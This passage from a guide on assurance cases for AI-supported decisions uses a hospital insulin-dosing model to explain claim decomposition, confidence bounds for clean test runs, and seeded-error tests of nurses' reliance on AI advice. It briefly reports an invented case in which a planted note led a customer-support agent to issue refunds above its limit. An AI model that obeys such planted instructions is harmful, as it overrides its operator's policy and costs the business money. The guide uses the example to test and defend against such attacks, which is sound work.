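A large case will probably need all four kinds of division, at different levels, but it is best to use only one in each step. If a single step lists "the model", "low blood sugar" and "older patients", nobody can say what would make the list complete.

### The usual branches for an AI-supported decision

There is no agreed list of branches for these cases. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests sub-claims about model behaviour, physical limits, fault containment, cybersecurity, recovery, human interaction and monitoring. A decision that affects a patient, an applicant or a claimant also raises questions about what the output means and how people can get a wrong decision changed. The six branches below cover most of these topics. The examples are for Ward 6, and their figures are invented.

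| Branch | Example of a sub-claim | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the output | Nurses understand that the number is the next dose, in units, and not the daily total | Nurses explain the number for several sample patients |
| Accuracy on local cases | At most one suggestion in 500 is dangerous | Specialists review suggestions for past Ward 6 patients |
| Fairness across groups | Patients with kidney disease receive dangerous suggestions at most twice as often as others | The same review, with results for each group |
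| Human use | After a dangerous suggestion, nurses enter a dangerous dose at most a quarter of the time | A simulated shift that includes some wrong suggestions |
| Safeguards | The software never displays a dose above the ceiling | Testers try to make it display one |
| Correction of wrong decisions | Staff discover a dangerous dose and begin treatment within 30 minutes | A rehearsal with a simulated patient |

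The claim about one dangerous dose in 1,000 entries doesn't need all six. Correction, for example, doesn't affect how often nurses enter a dangerous dose. It belongs under the wider claim that using the system on Ward 6 is acceptable, because a quick correction can prevent an injury.

The first branch is easy to forget because the output usually looks self-explanatory. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers part of it in its guidance on assurance cases, which is under review because of a change in the law. The ICO's *Annexe 5* starts from broad goals such as fairness and safety, then identifies the properties a system needs to achieve them. One example is the claim that the quantity the model predicts does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. If the insulin model learned to predict what doctors had prescribed in the past, its output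 would be the usual dose, which is not necessarily the right one. A test that compared its suggestions with old prescriptions would give excellent results even if those prescriptions were poor.

In government purchasing, two people normally score each bid for a contract. Lee and colleagues studied a system in which GPT-4o replaced one of them, and claimed that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In 200 synthetic cases, inconsistency between the two reviewers averaged 3.0% for pairs of people and 2.8% for a person with the AI system, against a limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues chose to measure consistency because nobody knows the correct score for a bid. That is sensible, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, or both favour large companies. These figures therefore support a branch about consistency, and the claims of safety and fairness need their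 own evidence. Lee and colleagues also measured fairness and the quality of the written reasons. Because the bids were synthetic, the assurance case also needs a sideclaim that they resemble real ones.

Branches that look separate in a diagram can depend on the same source. On Ward 6, the same specialists supply the reference doses for accuracy and for fairness, so a mistake in their method would undermine both branches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure, or whether the pieces apply under the same conditions. The simplest precaution is to state the shared assumption as a separate sub-claim (here, that the reference doses are sound) and connect it to every branch that depends on it.

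An assurance case can start from a published method. The University of York publishes Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), and a companion method called SACE for autonomous systems in complex environments. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* reports that organizations, regulators and government use and recommend both, although the centre is describing its own products. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader structure for the whole system, which it describes as balanced, integrated and grounded. These methods may be harder to apply to general-purpose models. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) points out that the complexity of building such models can exceed the limits of assurance methods designed for a specific context. A hospital that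 buys a system based on a general-purpose model may therefore be unable to complete a template's sections on training data, because only the supplier has that information. It should mark those sub-claims as unresolved rather than delete them.

### When to stop dividing

An author can divide claims indefinitely, and each new step needs another sideclaim. A practical rule is to stop when a named test could refute the sub-claim. A test is named when the assurance case specifies who will run it, on which cases, and what result would count against the sub-claim.

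Kaas and colleagues begin with the claim that the tool does not discriminate against patients, call it too general, and suggest a narrower claim about marginalized groups of patients. The narrower claim still can't be tested, because it doesn't specify the groups or what would count as discrimination. The next level could be the claim that the tool misses high blood pressure at most two percentage points more often in women than in men, among patients at one clinic in 2027. If that were false, a reviewer could show it from the clinic's records, so the author can stop dividing the claim there.

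The test of a sub-claim also has to bear on the claim above it. As an example, the ICO supports the claim that a system is "sufficiently robust" with an argument that its training included deliberately difficult inputs. Training records could show that this training didn't happen, but a system that had it might still fail on difficult inputs, so the branch also needs a test of the finished system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a case for preventing the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The case relies partly on an emergency protocol. A written protocol shows that staff have instructions, but one recorded objection is that people won't follow them under pressure. A realistic, unannounced drill could refute the claim that they will.

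Bloomfield and Rushby use a stricter condition for finishing the whole case, which is that no remaining doubt could change the decision. A sub-claim can be ready for testing long before anyone has dealt with every doubt about it.

Some sub-claims never become testable, however finely they are divided. For example, the hospital may have to rely on the supplier's promise not to change the model before 31 August, because a test in March cannot show whether the supplier will keep that promise in July. The hospital should label this claim as an assumption and name the person who will check the model's version each week.

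## Testing the sub-claims at the bottom of the tree

On Ward 6, the two specialists found no dangerous dose among 2,000 suggestions for past patients. To support the sub-claim that at most one suggestion in 500 is dangerous with this result, the hospital first has to check what the specialists measured and show that the result applies to the ward's future patients.

### From a measurement to a useful claim

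*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from conventional software. Engineers test a program against its requirements and record how much of the code the tests exercised. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of coverage. The useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging code, which a fault could reactivate with unpredictable results. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory about testing and a sideclaim, for example that the engineers measured coverage on the compiled program rather than its source code.

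A measured claim should be plain enough that anyone with the files can check it. It can still be wrong, for example if the insulin software timed out on 60 difficult patients and the team left them out of the count. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sets out how to test systems that read invoices and bank statements, and requires evaluators to count failed and timed-out outputs. Lonkar also treats the experts' reference answers as measurements that can contain errors. Two people should label each critical item independently, and the record should include their original answers as well as the agreed one. If the evidence is truly ambiguous, evaluators should record that instead of inventing a single right answer.

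The step to the useful claim is harder to check because both claims often use the same words. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes comparing them on five points. For Ward 6, the comparison might look like this:

| | Specialists' review | Useful claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model 4.2 in the test laboratory | The system on the ward |
| Population | Past patients | Patients from March to August |
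| Conditions | Complete, corrected records | Records as they stand during a shift |
| Outcome | The suggested dose is dangerous | The suggested dose is dangerous |
| Period | Two weeks in February | Six months |

Only the outcome matches. For every other row, the hospital needs either a reason to think the difference is harmless or a better test.

Reynolds describes companies that skipped this step. They advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases, but they published no evidence about the answers. Magesh and colleagues later tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both companies' tools.

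Adding another good result doesn't necessarily help. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in its drafts. Both results are sound, but neither test measures how often the tool fails to find a controlling case. If that happens for 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be defective.

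### Whether a bad system would also pass

A result can fit a claim and still be very weak evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, including its negation. One way to express this is a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

C is the useful claim and E is the measured result. P(E|C) is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the measure is zero and the result is no evidence either way.

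Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale for assessors, on which "very confident" means 0.99, "confident" means 0.9 and "surprised" means 0.1. Suppose the specialists test the insulin model only on straightforward patients. They would be very confident that a safe model would pass, but also confident that an unsafe one would. In base-10 logarithms, the measure is log(0.99/0.9), or about 0.04. If the model passes, an assessor who thought it had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 52%.

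The specialists could instead choose patients with kidney disease, recent steroid treatment or missed meals. If they think an unsafe model would have only a 10% chance of passing this test, the measure is log(0.99/0.1), or about 1. The same assessor's confidence should rise from 50% to 91%. The reported result of both tests would be that the model made no dangerous suggestions.

Repeating the same test also adds little. After the model has passed the test with 500 straightforward patients, nobody would be surprised if it passed with another 500, whether or not it was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would still be surprising, which usually means a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the software's code.

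They also warn that each part of a claim needs its own evidence, because evidence can support the whole claim without supporting every part. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but no more likely to be red. In the same way, a good result on an accuracy test makes it more likely that a model is both accurate and used well by nurses, but provides no information about how nurses use it.

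The weakness of Good's measure is that a claim can be false in many ways. The claim "at most one in 500" is false for a model that makes a dangerous suggestion once in 499 cases, but no practical test will distinguish that model from an acceptable one. It helps to specify which bad model the test needs to detect. If one model errs once in 500 cases and another errs once in 50, a run of 20 cases without an error multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by only 1.4, while an error-free run of 500 multiplies them by about 9,000.

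Assessors can calculate these probabilities for claims about rates, but have to estimate them for most other claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supports asking experts to consider several such measures. The estimates seem most useful before a test is run, when the team can still choose a harder test.

### Recording the status of a claim

The hospital now needs a consistent way to record what its tests have established, such as R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), which Srivastava published in November 2026. Srivastava says that none of R-BED has been empirically validated and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that trained reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence more often than they would by chance.

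R-BED records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision separately, and has separate rules for the decision. A pass therefore doesn't automatically change a claim's status. A claim can be supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and marking it not applicable requires a written justification that others can review.

In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-support agent can issue refunds, and one claim is that a planted note cannot make it override the refund policy. In three of 20 trials, such a note led the agent to request a refund above its limit. This refutes the claim without any statistics, because the claim allows no exceptions. For a claim that sets a maximum rate, a sensible rule would be to call it refuted when even the lowest rate compatible with the result exceeds that maximum.

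The record also shows how independent the evaluator was:

| Level | Who produced the evidence | Ward 6 example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The supplier's developers |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | Another team under the supplier's head of product |
| I2 | An independent function in the organization, with its own reporting line | The hospital's internal audit department |
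| I3 | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A university laboratory with no stake in the sale |

A consultancy that hopes for more work from the supplier would not reach I3, even though it is a separate company. Srivastava notes that independence does not make evidence correct. A university can also choose patients who are too easy. Another of R-BED's untested but plausible hypotheses is that independent testers find failures that a system's own team misses.

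### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Let p be the true rate of dangerous suggestions. Each suggestion is safe with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n independent suggestions are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper confidence bound at level c is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 1 − c:

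(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At the 95% level, c is 0.95. Solving for n shows that a given limit requires log(1 − c) / log(1 − limit) clean trials, rounded up. Srivastava gives the counts for limits of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001, and the same formula gives the count for Ward 6's limit of 0.002.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (one in 10) | 29 |
| 0.01 (one in 100) | 299 |
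| 0.002 (one in 500) | 1,497 |
| 0.001 (one in 1,000) | 2,995 |

The bound is approximately 3/n. The specialists' 2,000 clean cases give a bound of 0.0015, or about one in 670, so they would support a limit of one in 500 but not one in 1,000.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. An assessor's confidence in the claim also depends on what else they know about the system.

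If the specialists had found one dangerous suggestion in 2,000 cases, the bound would have risen to about one in 420 and left the claim unresolved, even though the observed rate would have been only a quarter of the limit. They would have needed about 2,370 cases to support the claim with one error. Even a model well within the limit, erring on average once in 2,000 cases, has only a 47% chance of getting through 1,497 without an error. The hospital should therefore plan a test that allows for a few errors, and fix its size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the bound looks good, the 95% figure no longer holds.

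It should also choose the type of bound in advance. The counts above use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on the side of high error rates. Srivastava's refund example uses two-sided intervals, with 2.5% on each side. None of 25 forced attempts to obtain a refund above the limit succeeded, but the upper bound of 0.137 exceeded the 0.10 threshold, so the claim stayed unresolved. After the company added a separate authorization check, none of 60 attempts succeeded, which lowered the bound to 0.060 and supported the claim. A one-sided bound would give the same status in both cases. After 30 attempts with no successes, however, the claim would be supported under a one-sided bound (0.095) but unresolved under a two-sided one (0.116).

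Testing alone cannot show that a system meets a very strict limit on its failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical failures in commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and estimate that showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years. If the hospital wants a similarly strict guarantee for its dose ceiling, it will need other evidence, such as an analysis of the few lines of code that enforce the ceiling.

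### When the trials are not independent or realistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from real use. If either assumption fails, the true rate may be well above the calculated bound.

Suppose the 2,000 suggestions came from only 100 patients, 20 from each. If the model tends to get all of a patient's doses right or all of them wrong, the specialists effectively have 100 trials. The bound is then about 3%, or one in 34, and the claim is unresolved. The effective number of trials is probably between 100 and 2,000, but counting patients is the cautious choice. Lonkar gives the same warning about pages from one bank statement and invoices that use one supplier's template.

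*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero in AI developers' reports, which raise the same problem. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A "0%" reported without counts is even less useful, because it could mean none in ten or, after rounding, four in 1,000. The paper selected one early qualifying document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

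The trials also have to resemble real use. Lonkar asks evaluators to sample from a documented list of the cases the system will face. If the specialists picked 2,000 tidy records, their bound applies only to patients with tidy records. Deliberate attacks are even harder to represent in a trial, because an attacker will look for the method that works. Srivastava's 60 forced refunds therefore support a claim about the kinds of attempt the testers made, but provide little evidence about cleverer ones.

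Repeated testing raises the chance that a model that should fail will pass. Suppose a supplier tests five versions of a model, all slightly worse than the limit, and each has nearly a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one will pass is about 23%. If the supplier submits only the passing result, it will look to the hospital like a proper 95% test. Lonkar recommends a final set of test cases that nobody has used to choose or adjust the system.

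The same arithmetic applies to a case with several branches. If each of six sub-claims has its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 30%. The hospital can keep that chance to 5% by dividing the 5% among the six sub-claims, but each test will then need about 60% more clean trials.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 clean cases came from patients with kidney disease. The bound for this group alone is about 1.5%, or one in 67. The claim that at most one suggestion in 500 is dangerous is therefore supported for patients as a whole but unresolved for those with kidney disease.

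Finding no errors in only 200 cases could be luck. If the model made a dangerous suggestion for one in 100 patients with kidney disease, five times the limit, the specialists would still have a 13% chance of seeing no errors.

To support the claim for patients with kidney disease, the hospital needs 1,497 clean cases from that group. It can include more of these patients in the test than their real share, but must then weight each group's results by its real share when calculating the overall rate. If it doesn't know those shares, Lonkar advises reporting each group separately. The hospital won't have enough cases to test every combination, so it should choose the groups before the test, starting with those for whom an error is most likely or most harmful.

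Averaging different kinds of performance causes a similar problem. Lonkar proves that whenever a score is a weighted average, a system can score higher and still be worse on a critical measure. Suppose a bank gives equal weight to ten measures. System A is perfect on nine but misreads every minus sign, so it records every payment out of an account as a payment in. It still scores 0.9, higher than System B, which scores 0.8 on all ten. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical error and requiring the upper confidence bound to meet it. The average can then help to choose among the systems that pass.

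### Whether the records support the conclusion

Some evidence comes from records of past decisions instead of tests. The ward's log may show that a nurse entered a dose but not which version of the model suggested it. If so, the entry can't support a claim about model 4.2.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether different ways of judging such records detect these gaps. Each of its 64 synthetic cases is about one decision by an AI agent. The cases cover eight types of record, such as logs of an agent's steps and signed ledgers, and eight conditions. In one condition the records are complete. In the other seven, Solozobov removes or corrupts something, such as the policy that applied or the identity of whoever acted.

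The records are sufficient only if they establish everything the question about the decision requires. Depending on the question, this may include who acted and on whose authority, what they did, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data it touched, which versions were in use, and how strongly the record verifies these facts. Fixed rules supply the correct answers, which are "sufficient" in eight cases and "insufficient" in 56.

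The overclaim rate is the share of all cases in which a method wrongly judges the records sufficient.

| Method: accept the records if... | Cases accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|
| they include a trace of the agent's activity | 56 of 64 | 75% |
| they follow a valid data format | 56 of 64 | 75% |
| they include a ledger or similar signed record | 40 of 64 | 50% |
| they include all four documents on a checklist | 8 of 64 | 0% |
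| they pass a validator for that type of record | 8 of 64 | 0% |
| Solozobov's scorer finds every required property | 8 of 64 | 0% |

The three simplest methods accepted every case with a missing policy, missing authority or conflicting identities. A method that rejected everything would have an overclaim rate of 0%, so Solozobov also checked how often each method rejected sufficient records, and none of the six rejected any.

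The contrast between 75% and 0% overstates what these results show. The checklist and the validators gave the correct verdict in all 64 cases, so the more detailed scorer was no better at deciding whether the records were sufficient. Its advantage should be identifying what is missing, but only 56% of its judgments about individual properties were correct, and only 25% of those about what the agent had done. Because Solozobov constructed the cases, the rates also don't show how often real organizations overclaim.

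Before the hospital counts an old log entry as evidence, it can still use the list of properties to check that the entry identifies the patient's reading, the model version, the suggestion, the nurse and the dose the nurse entered.

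## Testing whether people use the AI's advice well

The specialists' 2,000 clean suggestions are evidence about the model. The calculation for Ward 6 also assumes that nurses enter a dangerous dose after at most a quarter of dangerous suggestions, and nobody has tested that yet. If nurses followed every dangerous suggestion, the overall rate would be about 2.25 dangerous doses in 1,000 entries, more than twice the limit.

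An assurance case can easily leave out evidence of whether people use the AI's advice well. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Habli, Preston and Sujan, 2025) describes much current safety assurance as narrow and technology-driven, with a focus on criteria such as overall performance.

### Why a good model and a competent nurse can do badly together

Suppose that on difficult cases the model is right 95% of the time, a nurse working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the nurse could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed, the final decision would be right in 99% of cases. If the nurse always sided with the wrong one, it would be right in only 76%, which is worse than either alone. If the nurse couldn't tell and picked at random, it would be right in 87.5%, which is still worse than the model alone.

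Doctors seem to find this difficult too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

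One likely reason is that people reject good advice. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

These results don't show that the hospital should remove the nurse. A written case contains everything the model needs, whereas a nurse may notice that a patient hasn't touched lunch. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

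### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured one or both, and found no agreement on how to count either.

Suppose nurses work through 500 difficult cases. For each one, they write down a dose, see the model's suggestion and then enter a final dose. A "wrong" dose means a dangerous one. All the counts are invented.

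| First dose | Suggestion | Final dose | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 36 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | 400 |

The simplest approach ignores the first dose. It counts every wrong final dose as over-reliance if the AI's suggestion was wrong, and as under-reliance if the suggestion was right.

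A newer approach counts only the cases in which either the nurse's first answer or the model's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often nurses corrected a wrong first answer when the model's advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

Raees and Papangelis also give formulas that divide by the total number of cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed. There are 88 such cases if the nurse and the model made the same mistake whenever both were wrong.

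| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, as a share of wrong suggestions | (10 + 12) / 60 | 37% |
| Relative self-reliance | 36 / (36 + 12) | 75% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of initial disagreements | 12 / 88 | 14% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of right suggestions | 16 / 440 | 4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24 / (24 + 16) | 60% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of initial disagreements | 16 / 88 | 18% |

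The hospital's sub-claim allows nurses to enter a dangerous dose after at most 25% of dangerous suggestions. The relevant figure is 37%, because the Ward 6 calculation multiplies it by the rate of all dangerous suggestions, including those where the nurse would have made the same mistake alone. A supplier could quote the 14% instead and appear to pass, so the case should specify the calculation as well as the threshold. RAIR and RSR are more useful for finding out why the nurse and the AI go wrong together.

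Two other common measures, how often people agree with the model and how confident they feel, cannot support the sub-claim. The agreement rate is 89% in this example, but it would also be high on a ward where the model was nearly always right and the nurses checked every dose. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, an experiment on autism diagnosis, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it didn't. They were somewhat more confident with the software than without it, but their confidence did not match the software's accuracy.

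Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer before showing the advice. Without that first answer, nobody can tell whether a person followed the model or had already reached the same conclusion. But nurses on Ward 6 don't have to choose a dose before they see the suggestion, and requiring this in a test may make them more careful than usual. The hospital should test the procedure the ward uses. It can still calculate the 37%, which requires only the suggestion and the final dose.

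### Running a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, the testers insert advice that they know is wrong and see what people do with it. On Ward 6, it could work like this:

1. The testers choose the errors. These should resemble mistakes the model makes, and the specialists should confirm that each dose is dangerous and that a nurse could discover this from the available information. Some cases should contain a problem about which the software gives no warning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following incorrect advice from missing something that the aid did not flag, and a test of wrong suggestions alone covers only the former.
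2. The safety committee sets the thresholds before anyone sees a result.
3. Nurses work a simulated shift with eight patients each and the usual interruptions. The seeded errors appear among ordinary suggestions. Doing this with real patients would require someone to intercept every seeded dose, and a single slip could injure a patient.
4. The testers record each suggestion, the dose the nurse entered, the time taken and any call for help.
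5. They check whether the nurse could overrule the software in practice, including at night.

Srivastava proposes several measures. Detection is the share of seeded errors that people notice. The testers also count how often people approve wrong advice, because a nurse may notice something odd and enter the dose anyway. They measure false rejection, the share of correct suggestions that people reject, because a nurse who rejected everything would detect every error without separating good advice from bad. If the typical review time is very short and people approve nearly everything, that suggests they are approving without looking. If a nurse has to call a doctor, the testers compare the delay with the time before the patient could come to harm.

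Srivastava treats the claim that reviewers' oversight works as refuted if they can't block or reverse an action, however many errors they spot. Srivastava also gives no credit for a team's tests of its own oversight when the possible harm is serious.

With 100 seeded errors, the upper confidence bound stays within 25% only if nurses enter a dangerous dose after no more than 17 of them. As with patients in the accuracy test, results from the same nurse are not independent, so the hospital may need more nurses.

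The test's main weakness is that errors come too often. At the permitted rate of one dangerous suggestion in 500, 100 errors would take 50,000 suggestions, or more than two years of entries on Ward 6. The testers have to pack them into a few shifts, and nurses who have just caught one error will probably look harder for the next. People generally monitor a system less closely when it is nearly always right, so the test may overestimate how many errors nurses would catch in normal work.

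Staff who know about the test may also take more care than usual. The hospital can announce that tests will happen without giving dates, but nurses will recognize a simulation. It can still compare review times in the test with those on the ward. If nurses take 20 seconds over each suggestion in the test and two seconds on the ward, the test result doesn't show how well they use the AI's advice in practice.

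Srivastava acknowledges that these tests are costly and that people can game them, for instance by choosing obvious errors or warning the staff. The measures, like the rest of R-BED, are untested. For these reasons, a bad result should count for more than a good one. If nurses miss half the errors when they know someone is watching, they are unlikely to do better on an ordinary night.

### What recent experiments found

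*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with the same basic design, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

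Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some of those assigned the flawed recommendations may never have seen the errors.

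The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points may include the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. A different experiment, with 223 health professionals, did include a comparison without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below baseline, so bad advice can be worse than no advice.

Warnings can help people use an AI's advice well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating from three other language models. This group scored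 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. A hospital that used this method would also have to test how often the traffic light is green for a dangerous recommendation.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians a total of 736 questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

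RAIR and RSR were almost equal, at 64.3% and 64.6%, but RSR differed greatly depending on whether the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a seeded-error test should include wrong suggestions with convincing reasons, because a test with only obvious mistakes would have made these physicians look much safer than they were.

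### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, could reduce over-reliance. The participants were crowd workers making decisions about nutrition, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for professionals.

Later work suggests that the order does matter for them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The researchers had expected a weaker effect in physicians, but explanations shown first affected physicians particularly strongly. Raees and Papangelis's review also lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. It lists several common kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no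 effect. However, 20 of its 22 studies used lay people.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer does not ensure that they use its advice well. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, yet they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Everett and colleagues found that AI helped whether people saw its answer before or after giving their own.

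Hiding the suggestion until the nurse has entered a dose seems worth trying on Ward 6. It would take extra time, and busy nurses might type any number to reveal the suggestion. It would also change the configured system, so the hospital would need to repeat the seeded-error test with the new procedure.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, objected more broadly to the many policies that let an agency use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person reviews its output. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the reviewer mainly makes the algorithm look legitimate and may take the blame when it fails. Green wanted agencies first to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

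The experiments support much of this, but also show that oversight can work under some conditions. Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it. Srivastava responds by treating human oversight like any other safeguard and crediting it only on the basis of test results. In doing so, Srivastava largely accepts Green's criticism of untested oversight. On Ward 6, the sub-claim about nurses therefore stays unresolved until the seeded-error test, even if hospital policy requires a nurse to approve every dose.

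*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) instead proposes that people state, with each consequential choice, what would have changed it, because someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve it. A nurse might write, "I accepted 14 units because the patient is eating normally; otherwise I would have asked the doctor." A colleague could check that against the patient's record. The supporting examples are mostly accounts of Lumbroso's own software projects, without a comparison group. Nurses could also learn to paste in a standard sentence, so it would be sensible to try the requirement first on unusually high doses.

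Lumbroso also cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score and could depart from what it implied. Their use of that discretion differed by race even when scores were identical. The system didn't require judges to give reasons that an outsider could assess, and the pattern was found only in a later statistical study. The study is observational, but it shows why a test of human review should compare results across groups, since reviewers can add unfairness as well as remove errors.

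None of these replies answers Green's question about whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. Nurses might catch 90% of dangerous suggestions from a system that gives patients no benefit. Elsewhere in its case, the hospital has to defend its choice to use the system.

### How evidence about people goes out of date

People's behaviour can change while the software stays the same. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* gives the example of a warning buzzer in British trains that sounds when a train passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will notice the buzzer and act. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. That assumption would then be false, even though the buzzer still works.

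The same thing could happen on Ward 6. In March, nurses who are new to the system may check every suggestion. By June, after hundreds of good suggestions, they may accept them as automatically as the drivers cancel the buzzer. A more accurate model could make this worse, because nurses would see fewer errors and have less reason to check. They may also lose some of their skill at recognizing a bad dose. Medical Economics reports a similar loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI. A seeded-error test of the nurses in March is therefore weak evidence about how well they will catch errors in June, even if the software hasn't changed.

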